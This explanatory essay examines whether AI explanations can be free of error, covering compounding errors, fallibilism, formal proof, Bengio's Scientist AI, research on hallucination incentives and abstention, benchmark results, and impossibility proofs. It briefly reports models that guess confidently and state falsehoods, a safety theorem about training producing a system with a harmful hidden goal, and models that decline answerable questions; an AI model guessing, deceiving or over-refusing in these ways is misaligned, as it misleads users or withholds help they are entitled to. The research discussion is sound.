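A system can be fully immune from error if its subject is narrow enough. A correctly printed table of the sums of one-digit numbers answers every question within its range, and a reader can check all 100 entries. Anyone who claims full immunity for a system therefore has to say which subject the claim covers.

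A perfect record doesn't show that a system is immune from error. If 1,024 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all ten right, but that person still has only a 50% chance of getting an eleventh right the same way. Tests of AI systems have a milder version of this problem. A system that is wrong 0.3% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of answering 1,000 unrelated test questions without a mistake.

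### How small errors add up

A low error rate for single claims can mean a high one for explanations, because an explanation is free of error only if all its claims are true. If errors are independent, so that one false claim makes the others no more likely to be false, then

chance of no false claim = (chance that each claim is true)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of claims.

| Chance that each claim is true | 5 claims | 20 claims | 100 claims |
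|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

For an explanation that makes 20 claims to have a 99% chance of being entirely true, each claim would need about a 99.95% chance of being true, or one error in 2,000. Even at 99.9% per claim, a service that gave a million such explanations a day would give about 20,000 with at least one false claim.

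Errors in real explanations are rarely independent. Suppose again that each of 20 claims is 99% likely to be true. If errors always came together, 99% of explanations would be free of error, and the other 1% would be wrong in every claim. If no explanation ever had more than one false claim, only 80% would be free of error. Any other pattern gives a figure between 80% and 99%.

Claims that build on one another tend to fail together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for a chain of arguments, which is to multiply the probabilities of the steps, each calculated assuming the earlier steps are true. If the first of 20 claims is 99% likely, and each later claim is 99.9% likely once everything before it is true, the whole chain is free of error about 97% of the time. For 20 independent claims that are each 99% likely, the figure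 is only 82%. But the failures in the chain may be worse, because claims that all follow from one false premise agree with one another, and a reader who looks for contradictions won't find any.

Errors can also be concentrated in one group of users. With an error rate of one in a thousand, everyone might get an occasional wrong answer, or people with one rare disease might get a wrong answer every time.

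### The argument from premises

Better reasoning would remove many errors, but it can't remove them all. The argument is short:

1. Valid reasoning preserves truth, but it doesn't supply it.
2. Explanations of events in the world rest on premises that come from observation, records or testimony.
3. These sources can be wrong without any sign of it inside the system that relies on them.
4. So no system can guarantee the truth of such an explanation by reasoning alone.

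To see why line 3 matters, imagine that the lender's system receives exactly the same file in two situations. The borrower missed both payments in the first, and somebody else missed them in the second. The file is the system's only information, so it must respond the same way in both situations, or with the same probabilities if chance plays a part. "You missed two payments" is false in the second situation, and "you missed no payments" is false in the first. To be sure of avoiding a falsehood, the system has to abstain or limit itself to a statement that is true in both, such as "your file lists two missed payments".

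A competent loan officer with the same file would say that the borrower missed the payments, and would usually be right about such files. Full immunity would require a system to answer wherever the officer does without ever making her mistakes, which is impossible when the evidence fits both situations. Someone could instead define "could answer" more strictly, so that it covers only questions a person can settle beyond any possibility of error. The argument would then no longer refute full immunity, but the system would hardly have to answer anything about the world. (Mathematical theorems also limit what programs can answer, but this argument doesn't depend on them.)

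Some false premises are detectable. LawZero's *Your AI sounds confident but that doesn't mean it's right* describes an experiment at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, in which researchers added one invented detail, such as a nonexistent lab test, to descriptions of patients. Leading models accepted the detail and built on it about two thirds of the time. Medical knowledge is enough to recognize that a test doesn't exist, but it may not be enough to recognize that a real test's result belongs to another patient.

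Testimony has the same weakness, and language models learn mostly from testimony. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that instructing a model to "only make true statements" doesn't guarantee that it will, because its training text includes examples of people who received such instructions and then lied or made mistakes.

### Fallibilism and the regress of reasons

More evidence can distinguish the two situations. The borrower's bank statements would show that she paid on time. But in a third possible situation, she missed the payments and the bank wrongly recorded them as made on time. Each check makes error less likely without ruling it out.

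Ancient sceptics turned this into a general problem. If every claim needs a reason, and every reason needs another, the chain must go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop at something unsupported. The borrower's file rests on a card company's report, which may rest on an employee who matched an account to a name, and so on. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs, such as those from direct observation, can properly end the chain. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another by forming a consistent whole. Neither answer rules out error, because people misread instruments, and consistent beliefs can be false, as when two credit reports agree because both use the same wrong entry.

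The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, writing in the late 19th century, concluded that reasoning can never give us absolute certainty, a view he called fallibilism. He also thought that inquiry could correct its own mistakes and that we shouldn't pretend to doubt what we don't really doubt, so fallibilism isn't scepticism. Karl Popper extended the point to the observations scientists use to test theories. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure for the time being, although they haven't reached solid ground.

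Fallibilism counts against *known* immunity for explanations of the world, because nobody could rule out every possible error in the premises. It doesn't imply that any particular explanation is false, or even that a given system will ever make a mistake. The example of the identical files counts against *full* immunity. Neither argument rules out *abstaining* immunity, which the program that always replies "I don't know" has, so the practical question is how much a system could explain without losing it.

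### Machine-checked proof

Lean, a widely used program for checking mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero to develop safer AI systems, treats such proofs as hard facts in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He treats the output of a program that someone has run the same way.

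Engineers can also prove that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. But the specification may not express what they wanted. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

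CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, and its developers proved that its translations are correct. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it with huge numbers of random programs. They found no wrong translations in the parts that the proof covered, although they found errors in every other compiler they tested. That is strong evidence for the method. But they also found that CompCert's formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor could not represent.

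The lender could prove that its software refuses exactly those applicants who score below 20. The proof would be sound, but the software would still refuse the borrower a loan she should have had, because the specification refers to her file rather than to what she actually did. A specification that mentioned her actual payments would be closer to the intention, but the software has access to those payments only through a record.

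Other intentions are hard to write down. In the interview, Bengio says that an absolute proof of safety would require a formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and he considers writing one essentially impossible where people and society are involved. The 2025 proposal compares the problem to drafting a law without loopholes. A proof checker can't verify that a formula matches the intention behind it, because it only compares formal texts and the intention isn't one.

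### Conditional explanations

A system could also avoid asserting its premises. "If your file is right, the lender refused you because you missed two payments" is true in both situations with identical files. This helps the borrower, since she can check whether her file is right.

A chatbot might tell a patient, "If this blood result is yours and the laboratory measured it correctly, you are short of iron." The explanation may be free of error, but it leaves her worse off because she now has to check the conditions herself, which is the hard part. A long explanation could have dozens of such conditions, and readers may skip them, much as participants in the study by Spillner and colleagues hardly read their explanations.

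Adding conditions to a statement can keep it from being false but leave it with little useful content. "If lime makes soil acidic, then soil treated with lime is acidic" is true, but it doesn't help the gardener whose hydrangeas changed colour. A system that put enough conditions on everything would be almost as unhelpful as the program that always replies "I don't know". A system can also state only the premises it has identified. If the lender's software treats everyone with the same name and date of birth as the same person, and nobody has listed that assumption, it will be missing from the explanation.

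### Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues have a more ambitious proposal, a system that estimates how likely its premises are. They call it Scientist AI. In the 2025 version, one part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories. The weight of a theory depends on how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

weight of a theory ∝ probability of the data if the theory is true × prior probability of the theory

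A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its description, so a shorter theory gets more weight than a longer one that fits equally well. Averaging over theories is meant to prevent overconfidence. If two equally good theories disagree about whether an action is harmful, an ordinary model may settle on one, whereas Scientist AI should report a probability in between. The same method applies to ambiguous instructions. The system could reject an action that is dangerous on any sufficiently plausible reading, so it wouldn't need a formula for harm.

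Here is how this might work for the borrower, with invented numbers. Suppose that 97% of entries like hers are correct and 3% belong to someone else. From the file alone, the system should report a 97% chance that she missed the payments. She then sends bank statements that show she paid on time. Suppose such statements would turn up 2% of the time if she had missed the payments, and 90% of the time if the entries were someone else's. Then

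chance that she missed them = (0.97 × 0.02) ÷ (0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.90) ≈ 42%

The system was right to change its answer. But its earlier answer, a 97% chance that the applicant had missed a payment, wasn't a mistake, even though she had missed none. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 applicants that figure, about three of them will have missed none. People can use probabilities to judge how much to trust an answer, but somebody still has to decide whether to lend to each of the 100.

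In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add a way to handle testimony. Before training, they would convert most text into records of who claimed what. Only measurements, proofs, the results of computations and hypotheses would appear as statements about the world. "A card company reported two missed payments" would be data, while "she missed two payments" would be a hypothesis with a probability. The lender's reply conflated the two, and separating them is the most useful part of the proposal for problems like hers.

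The 2026 paper doesn't claim immunity from error. It defines honesty as being calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and states that honesty in this sense "allows for fallibility". Even the ideal probabilities can mislead if there is too little data or the prior is bad, and a real system would only approximate them. Bengio says in the interview that neural networks will always make mistakes. A summary of his talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, puts the promise as "It may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie." Withholding knowledge in this way would not make a system immune from error, because it can be wrong without lying.

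The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a system that pursues a harmful goal. It groups possible systems by how well they meet the training objective and gives an upper limit:

chance of a dangerous system ≤ largest share of dangerous systems in any group × how much training can increase that share

If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. The team argues that both quantities are small but hasn't measured them. The argument for a small share assumes that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, but a single error was enough to mislead the borrower. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the case rests on assumptions and doesn't cover "one-off honest mistakes". Of Taylor's three physicians, the design is meant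 to rule out the one who lies, but it wouldn't rule out the one who is honestly mistaken. On Taylor's view of autonomy, that would still remove the more important threat, as long as nobody used the system to deceive people.

Averaging also fails if the true theory is missing. If the system never considers that the entries might be someone else's, it will be almost certain that she missed the payments. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where the only way to be sure of finding every mountain is to visit every spot. They conclude that scientific knowledge is "always provisional". They would give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, which helps only with known possibilities.

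A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, raises the further objection that a system that neither acts on the world nor starts with causal assumptions can't discover the right causal model, because data alone can't show which of two correlated things causes the other. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes usually come before their effects. Bengio answers in the interview that the system could learn from records of what happened when other people or machines acted. This meets much of the objection if somebody has done the relevant experiment. Otherwise, the system should spread its probability over several causal theories, which reflects its uncertainty accurately but may not tell a patient why she is ill.

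Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, worried that Scientist AI might answer "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics and science. Bengio replied that it would give a probability far from 0 and 1, which is what we should want when it doesn't know. Today's language models often guess instead, because of how developers train and test them. But nobody can yet say how often Scientist AI would have a confident answer to the questions people care about. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for converting text into records of claims but does not provide a finished method. It treats the hope that the system can extend the idea of a factual statement from mathematics to human affairs as an assumption to test.

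Someone must also choose how confident the system has to be before it answers. With a threshold of 99%, it wouldn't tell the borrower that she had missed two payments, because her file supports only 97% confidence. It could still tell her that a card company had reported two missed payments, and she could dispute the report.

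## Why language models state falsehoods and what abstaining can prevent

A language model can avoid stating a falsehood by abstaining, but models often guess instead. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

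*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces false answers from language models to two causes. The first stage of training makes some false output statistically unavoidable, and the tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

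### Producing text and recognising errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Falsehoods in the collection would cause some false output, so Kalai and colleagues assume that it contains none. They then show that producing true text is harder than telling true text from false, because anyone with a model that produces text can also use it to classify text as true or false.

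Picture a sorting test in which half of the items are valid texts of the kind in the training collection, and the other half are random picks from all plausible errors. A language model gives every text a probability. To sort with it, mark a text as valid if its probability is above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors), and as an error otherwise. The theorem is then

rate of false output ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

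The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces the texts it marks as valid and how often those texts occur in the source of the training data.

A numerical example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors and the model marks one as valid. That error makes up 1 in 2,000 of the sorting test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the model marks as errors some valid texts that make up 30% of the training source, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, 30% of the texts the model produces also come from below the threshold. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, so unless there are many of them, nearly all of that 30% must be false.

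A birthday the model has no information about is an extreme case. Suppose the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below that, so the model marks every date as an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so its error rate on the test is 50%. By the theorem, the model's output must then be false at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

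The result depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too little total probability to the texts it classifies as valid, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training tends to raise them. A version of the theorem for questions and answers also assumes that the training questions resemble the ones users ask. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when it doesn't hold.

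### Facts that appear only once

The theorem allows a pretrained model to get some things right. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn to recognise mistakes in them. But it can't work out a birthday that is missing from that text, because birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Nearly every country's capital appears many times, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

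Facts that appear only once in the training text give a clue to how much the text lacks. Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If many of the people in a collection of obituaries appear only once, the collection has probably missed many others. A model could memorise the people who appear once, but it would still make errors about those the collection missed. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses the rest at random. Its error rate is close to their lower limit on errors, so nobody could raise that limit much in this setting.

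The 20% is approximate. With probability of at least 99%, the full result is

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ *E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

where *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples and a δ of zero, a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With a billion examples, it guarantees about 19%. The proof also assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, and that each has one correct answer with one way of writing it.

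Explanations usually combine general regularities with facts about individual cases. Many gardening books describe how lime affects soil, but general text would not reveal whether a particular borrower missed two payments.

Other errors occur because a model is badly suited to its task. The dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model can't reliably complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" rather than "his mind", because its prediction depends only on "out of". If half of such sentences begin with "He" instead of "She", it will be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues suspect that something similar explains invented references. Books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places, so few of them should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for making them up. A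 neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

### After further training

Developers train a model further before they release it, and the lower limit doesn't force the resulting model to state falsehoods. Suppose that 10% of the training examples are the reply "I don't know", and that the final model always gives this reply. It never states a falsehood, but when used as a sorter it rejects all the other valid texts, which are 45% of the test. It also produces "I don't know" 100% of the time instead of 10%, so δ is 90%. Subtracting δ from twice the 45% sorting error brings the lower limit to zero.

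Further training can therefore reduce hallucinations by making a model miscalibrated in this sense, so that it abstains where it would have guessed after pretraining alone. Such a model can still be calibrated in the sense intended for Bengio's Scientist AI, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It can also look up facts that were missing from its training text.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

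Further training may be able to remove hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with even a slight chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

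value of a guess = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. At 60% confidence, a guess has an expected score of 0.6 if errors carry no penalty. If an error loses 3 points, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. Guessing and abstaining are equally good at the abstention threshold, *p* = *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), where *p* is confidence and *L* is the penalty for an error.

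| Cost of an error | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Value of a guess at 60% | Value of a guess at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that states more falsehoods. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, o4-mini scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

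Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even that test might score such an admission below a passable answer that contains falsehoods. They argue that a separate test for hallucination can do little as long as the scores that decide a model's reputation reward guessing.

This shows that the incentive exists. It is weaker evidence about how much hallucination the incentive has caused, since the paper doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules.

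### A test on four models

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, for example that a wrong answer loses 1 point. A model can then guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but test designers have usually done it without telling the model.

To see what different rules would encourage, they ran SimpleQA on four leading models of late 2025, with and without a simple consistency check. In the check, a model answers a question twice, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands. If not, the model abstains. These are the results when the questions didn't mention scoring, with the error rates worked out from the published scores:

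| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check prevented many errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-5, the threshold is about a quarter.

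When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the check improved every model's score. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. When the stated penalty was zero, the rules didn't allow abstaining, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in accuracy under this procedure (GPT-5 went from 0.50 to 0.51) therefore don't show that models could abstain without losing points.

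The results with high penalties are more worrying. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model was right on fewer than three quarters of the questions it answered, although its instructions were to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right.

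### Whether hallucinations are inevitable

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the first version of the paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable, since language models can abstain when uncertain. It concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable. But recognising that it cannot answer a question can take a model less ability than answering it would. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

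The claim is right about guesses, but a model that abstains when uncertain can still be wrong. With a threshold of 90% and perfectly calibrated confidence, it could be wrong in as many as one in ten of its answers. To avoid every error by abstaining, it would have to answer only when it was certain, and its certainty would have to guarantee truth. A model can also be confident for a bad reason. It may be sure of a myth that thousands of websites repeat, and the borrower's file strongly supports the false claim that she missed two payments. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming error-free training data.

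Abstaining at the right moment also requires some signal that an answer is likely to be wrong. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for one inside ten small open models. They gave each model answerable and unanswerable questions and measured whether its internal state favoured starting an answer or a phrase such as "I don't know". This measure matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

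The models had an imperfect signal for distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. Given one question of each kind, they leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Components in earlier layers tended to build up a preference for answering, while components that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse it.

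This partly supports OpenAI, because some failures occurred when the model didn't use information it already had. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a small add-on to read the relevant components, decisions about whether to answer became 12.2 percentage points more accurate, and the models wrongly declined answerable questions much less often. But many of the test questions were unanswerable by design, for instance because the researchers had removed a necessary document. A model that has learned a wrong answer to an ordinary question may give no signal that it should abstain.

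The consistency check has the same weakness, because it catches a model that invents a new birthday each time but not one that repeats the same mistake. Even with the check, the models in the four-model test answered 9% to 20% of all the questions incorrectly. Of the questions they chose to answer, they got 13% (Gemini 3 Pro) to 37% (Claude Opus 4.5) wrong.

How well a model abstains also varies from task to task. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify microbes with invented names and could answer "NA" for an unknown species. Hallucination rates ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano, a small model, to 92%. The low rate for gpt-5-nano fits OpenAI's point about small models. However, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the same model had a hallucination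 rate of 85.1% in conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, compared with 71.8% for the full-sized GPT-5. Models may find it easier to abstain on an invented species because nothing about it is familiar, whereas a question about a real court case gives them plenty of familiar material for a wrong answer.

### Error rates in autumn 2026

The most recent broad figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. It tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error counts as −1 and an abstention as 0. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

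Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that weren't fully correct

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. In spring 2026, Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reported a rate of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it answered wrongly on 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all the questions.

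The published figures are enough to work out roughly how two of the current leaders behave, and how they would compare under other penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score if an error costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model in the test and suits someone who wants a quick suggestion she can easily check. Carbon is better for someone who will act on the answer without checking, because it is wrong much less often, though it leaves far more questions unanswered.

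Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. But it isn't among the three highest scorers, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and left at least about half, possibly many more, without a full answer. In an earlier edition of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but this tiny model must have declined or only partly answered more than half of the questions.

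Models have improved on this measure. When the test began in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The October edition dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The rise from 13 to 54 therefore probably understates the progress.

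Short factual questions are easier for models than explanations, which make many claims and may have to connect them to sources. The conversations The Decoder describes are closer to explanations, though the models are older. The best of these systems, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. On research questions, search cut the rate at which it cited nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%, but in 29.5% of cases the source still didn't support the content.

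Language models can get even easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that measures how often models answer easy questions correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

### What abstaining costs the user

A scoring rule that gives zero points for abstaining treats it as harmless. But when a person has to decide anyway, the harm depends on what they will do without an answer. Suppose a wrong decision does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and a chatbot's best answer is 60% likely to be right. Following that answer is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so under the scoring rule the chatbot should abstain. A patient who can phone a pharmacist instead loses little. But if she has nobody to ask and would be right only 30% of the time by herself, her own guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8,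 and she would be better off following the chatbot's answer.

Abstaining also burdens some people more than others. If models are least reliable about facts that appear rarely in their training text, a careful model will abstain most often on those facts. Someone with a rare illness, who may have fewer doctors and websites to turn to, will get "I don't know" more often than someone with a common one. That is still better than confidently inventing answers, but a model's overall abstention rate doesn't show who goes without help.

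Models can also decline questions they could have answered. Similarly, models that had become more likely to challenge false premises also objected to sound questions. If a chatbot abstains when the law requires an explanation, an employee has to find the explanation instead.

A system could instead give its best answer and state how confident it is, which would help the patient who has nobody to ask. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining is deliberately simple, and that tests should also be able to give credit for phrases such as "I would guess". But they also note that some users ignore warnings about low confidence, and for those users it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer.

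The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, and users seldom say what is at stake. Guessing wrong about an acronym wastes a few minutes, but about how many people a lift can carry, it could injure someone. The direction of the error also matters, because overstating the lift's capacity is much worse than understating it.

A model that can't reliably give a complete answer can sometimes leave out the details it is unsure of, or ask for more information. If a patient asks why her new medicine makes her dizzy, a chatbot might reliably explain that the drug lowers blood pressure, say that it doesn't know how often dizziness occurs at her dose, and ask what else she is taking.

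## Mathematical proofs about systems that never err

A chatbot can avoid many errors by leaving out what it is unsure of, and better training can prevent others. But mathematicians have proved that for some subjects no program could get every answer right, however good its training. These proofs concern questions about programs, numbers and formal statements, so they don't depend on wrong files or rare facts. They rule out different things depending on whether the system may abstain.

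### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten finishes, while one that searches until it finds an even number ending in 7 never does. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can tell the two kinds apart in every case, so mathematicians call this task, the halting problem, undecidable. If someone had a checker that correctly answered "stops" or "runs forever" for every program, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so a system that has to answer every question of this kind will get some of them wrong. It will get infinitely many wrong, because a programmer could correct a finite number of mistakes with a list of exceptions, and that would produce the perfect checker that can't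 exist.

### Accurate, trusted and as capable as a person

A checker that may say "don't know" can escape this trap. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that it pays a price for doing so. Their paper appeared at FORC 2026, a conference on the foundations of responsible computing. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain.
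- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

No system can have all three properties. Accuracy here is the same as abstaining immunity, but trust is weaker than known immunity, because people can assume a system is accurate when nobody has established that it is.

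The proof uses a program that refers to itself, much like Turing's. Call the AI system A and the program G. In the simplest version, A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. G does the following:

1. Run A on the question "Does G stop?"
2. If A answers "G stops", run forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

The argument then takes five steps:

1. If A answered "G stops", G would run forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
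2. Since A doesn't give this answer, G reaches its third line and stops.
3. So if A is accurate, G stops.
4. People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they conclude that G stops.
5. A can't say that G stops, by step 1. It can't say that G runs forever either, because that is false. It has to abstain.

A's developers could train it to recognise G and give the right answer. But that would make it a different system, and the same method would produce a new program for which that system can't give the right answer.

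Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other questions about what programs do. Suppose that A checks whether software is harmless. A program could run A on its own code, delete the user's files if A labels it harmless, and otherwise do nothing. If A is accurate, it can't label this program harmless, so the program does nothing and is in fact harmless. They prove a similar result for planning, where the system has to find a series of moves that leads to a goal or show that there is none.

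### How much the proof depends on trust

Step 3 is a conditional statement that people can accept without trusting A. A system with a wider range of outputs than A's could even print "if I am accurate, G stops" without making a mistake. People reach the unconditional conclusion in step 4 by adding the premise that A is accurate, so their proof is only as reliable as that premise. Panigrahy and Sharan don't require trust to be based on a proof, and acknowledge that it can be based on incomplete tests or a mistaken theory.

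This matters because their definition of human-level reasoning refers to solutions that a person can *prove*. If someone has proved that A is accurate, people can prove something that A can't say. If A has only passed a thousand tests, people have a valid argument from the well-supported premise that A is accurate, which is a much smaller advantage. If that premise is false, their explanation of why G stops is falsely premised in the same way as "you missed two payments", and G may run forever.

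In the simplest version, people can learn that G stops without trusting A. Anyone with enough time can ask A the question, see it abstain, and conclude from the third line that G stops. An accurate system that always finishes therefore falls short of what a patient person can do. Trusting A only lets people know the answer without waiting for A.

The assumption that A is accurate matters more in the general version of the proof, where A may run forever on some questions. There, G receives a program together with a step-by-step record of A's work on it. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that the program always stops, G runs that program. Otherwise G stops at once. One wrong verdict could make G run forever, and there are infinitely many possible verdicts, so nobody can establish by running programs that G always stops. To conclude that it does, people have to assume that A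 is accurate.

This argument doesn't depend on the people being human. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could draw the same conclusion about G. A can't safely use the assumption itself, because if it reasoned "I am accurate, so G stops" and gave that answer, G would run forever.

### Calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that give probabilities instead of committing to an answer, like Bengio's proposed Scientist AI. They let the system's answers vary from one run to the next, and treat the share of runs in which it answers "stops" as its probability that the program stops. The system counts as calibrated if, for every program it doesn't always abstain on, this share is within 25 percentage points of the program's real chance of stopping.

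The new program runs the system many times on the program's own code. If the system answers "stops" more than half the time, the program almost always runs forever. If the system answers "stops" less than half the time, but at least occasionally, the program stops with a probability of at least 99%. The system is badly calibrated in both cases. It is also badly calibrated if it answers "stops" exactly half the time, because the program will then probably never finish counting. The system can stay calibrated only by never answering "stops", and in that case the program stops with a probability of at least 99%.

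The theorem requires the system to be nearly right about every program. This is much stricter than the usual kind of calibration, which a system can achieve on average while being badly wrong about particular cases. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the usual kind.

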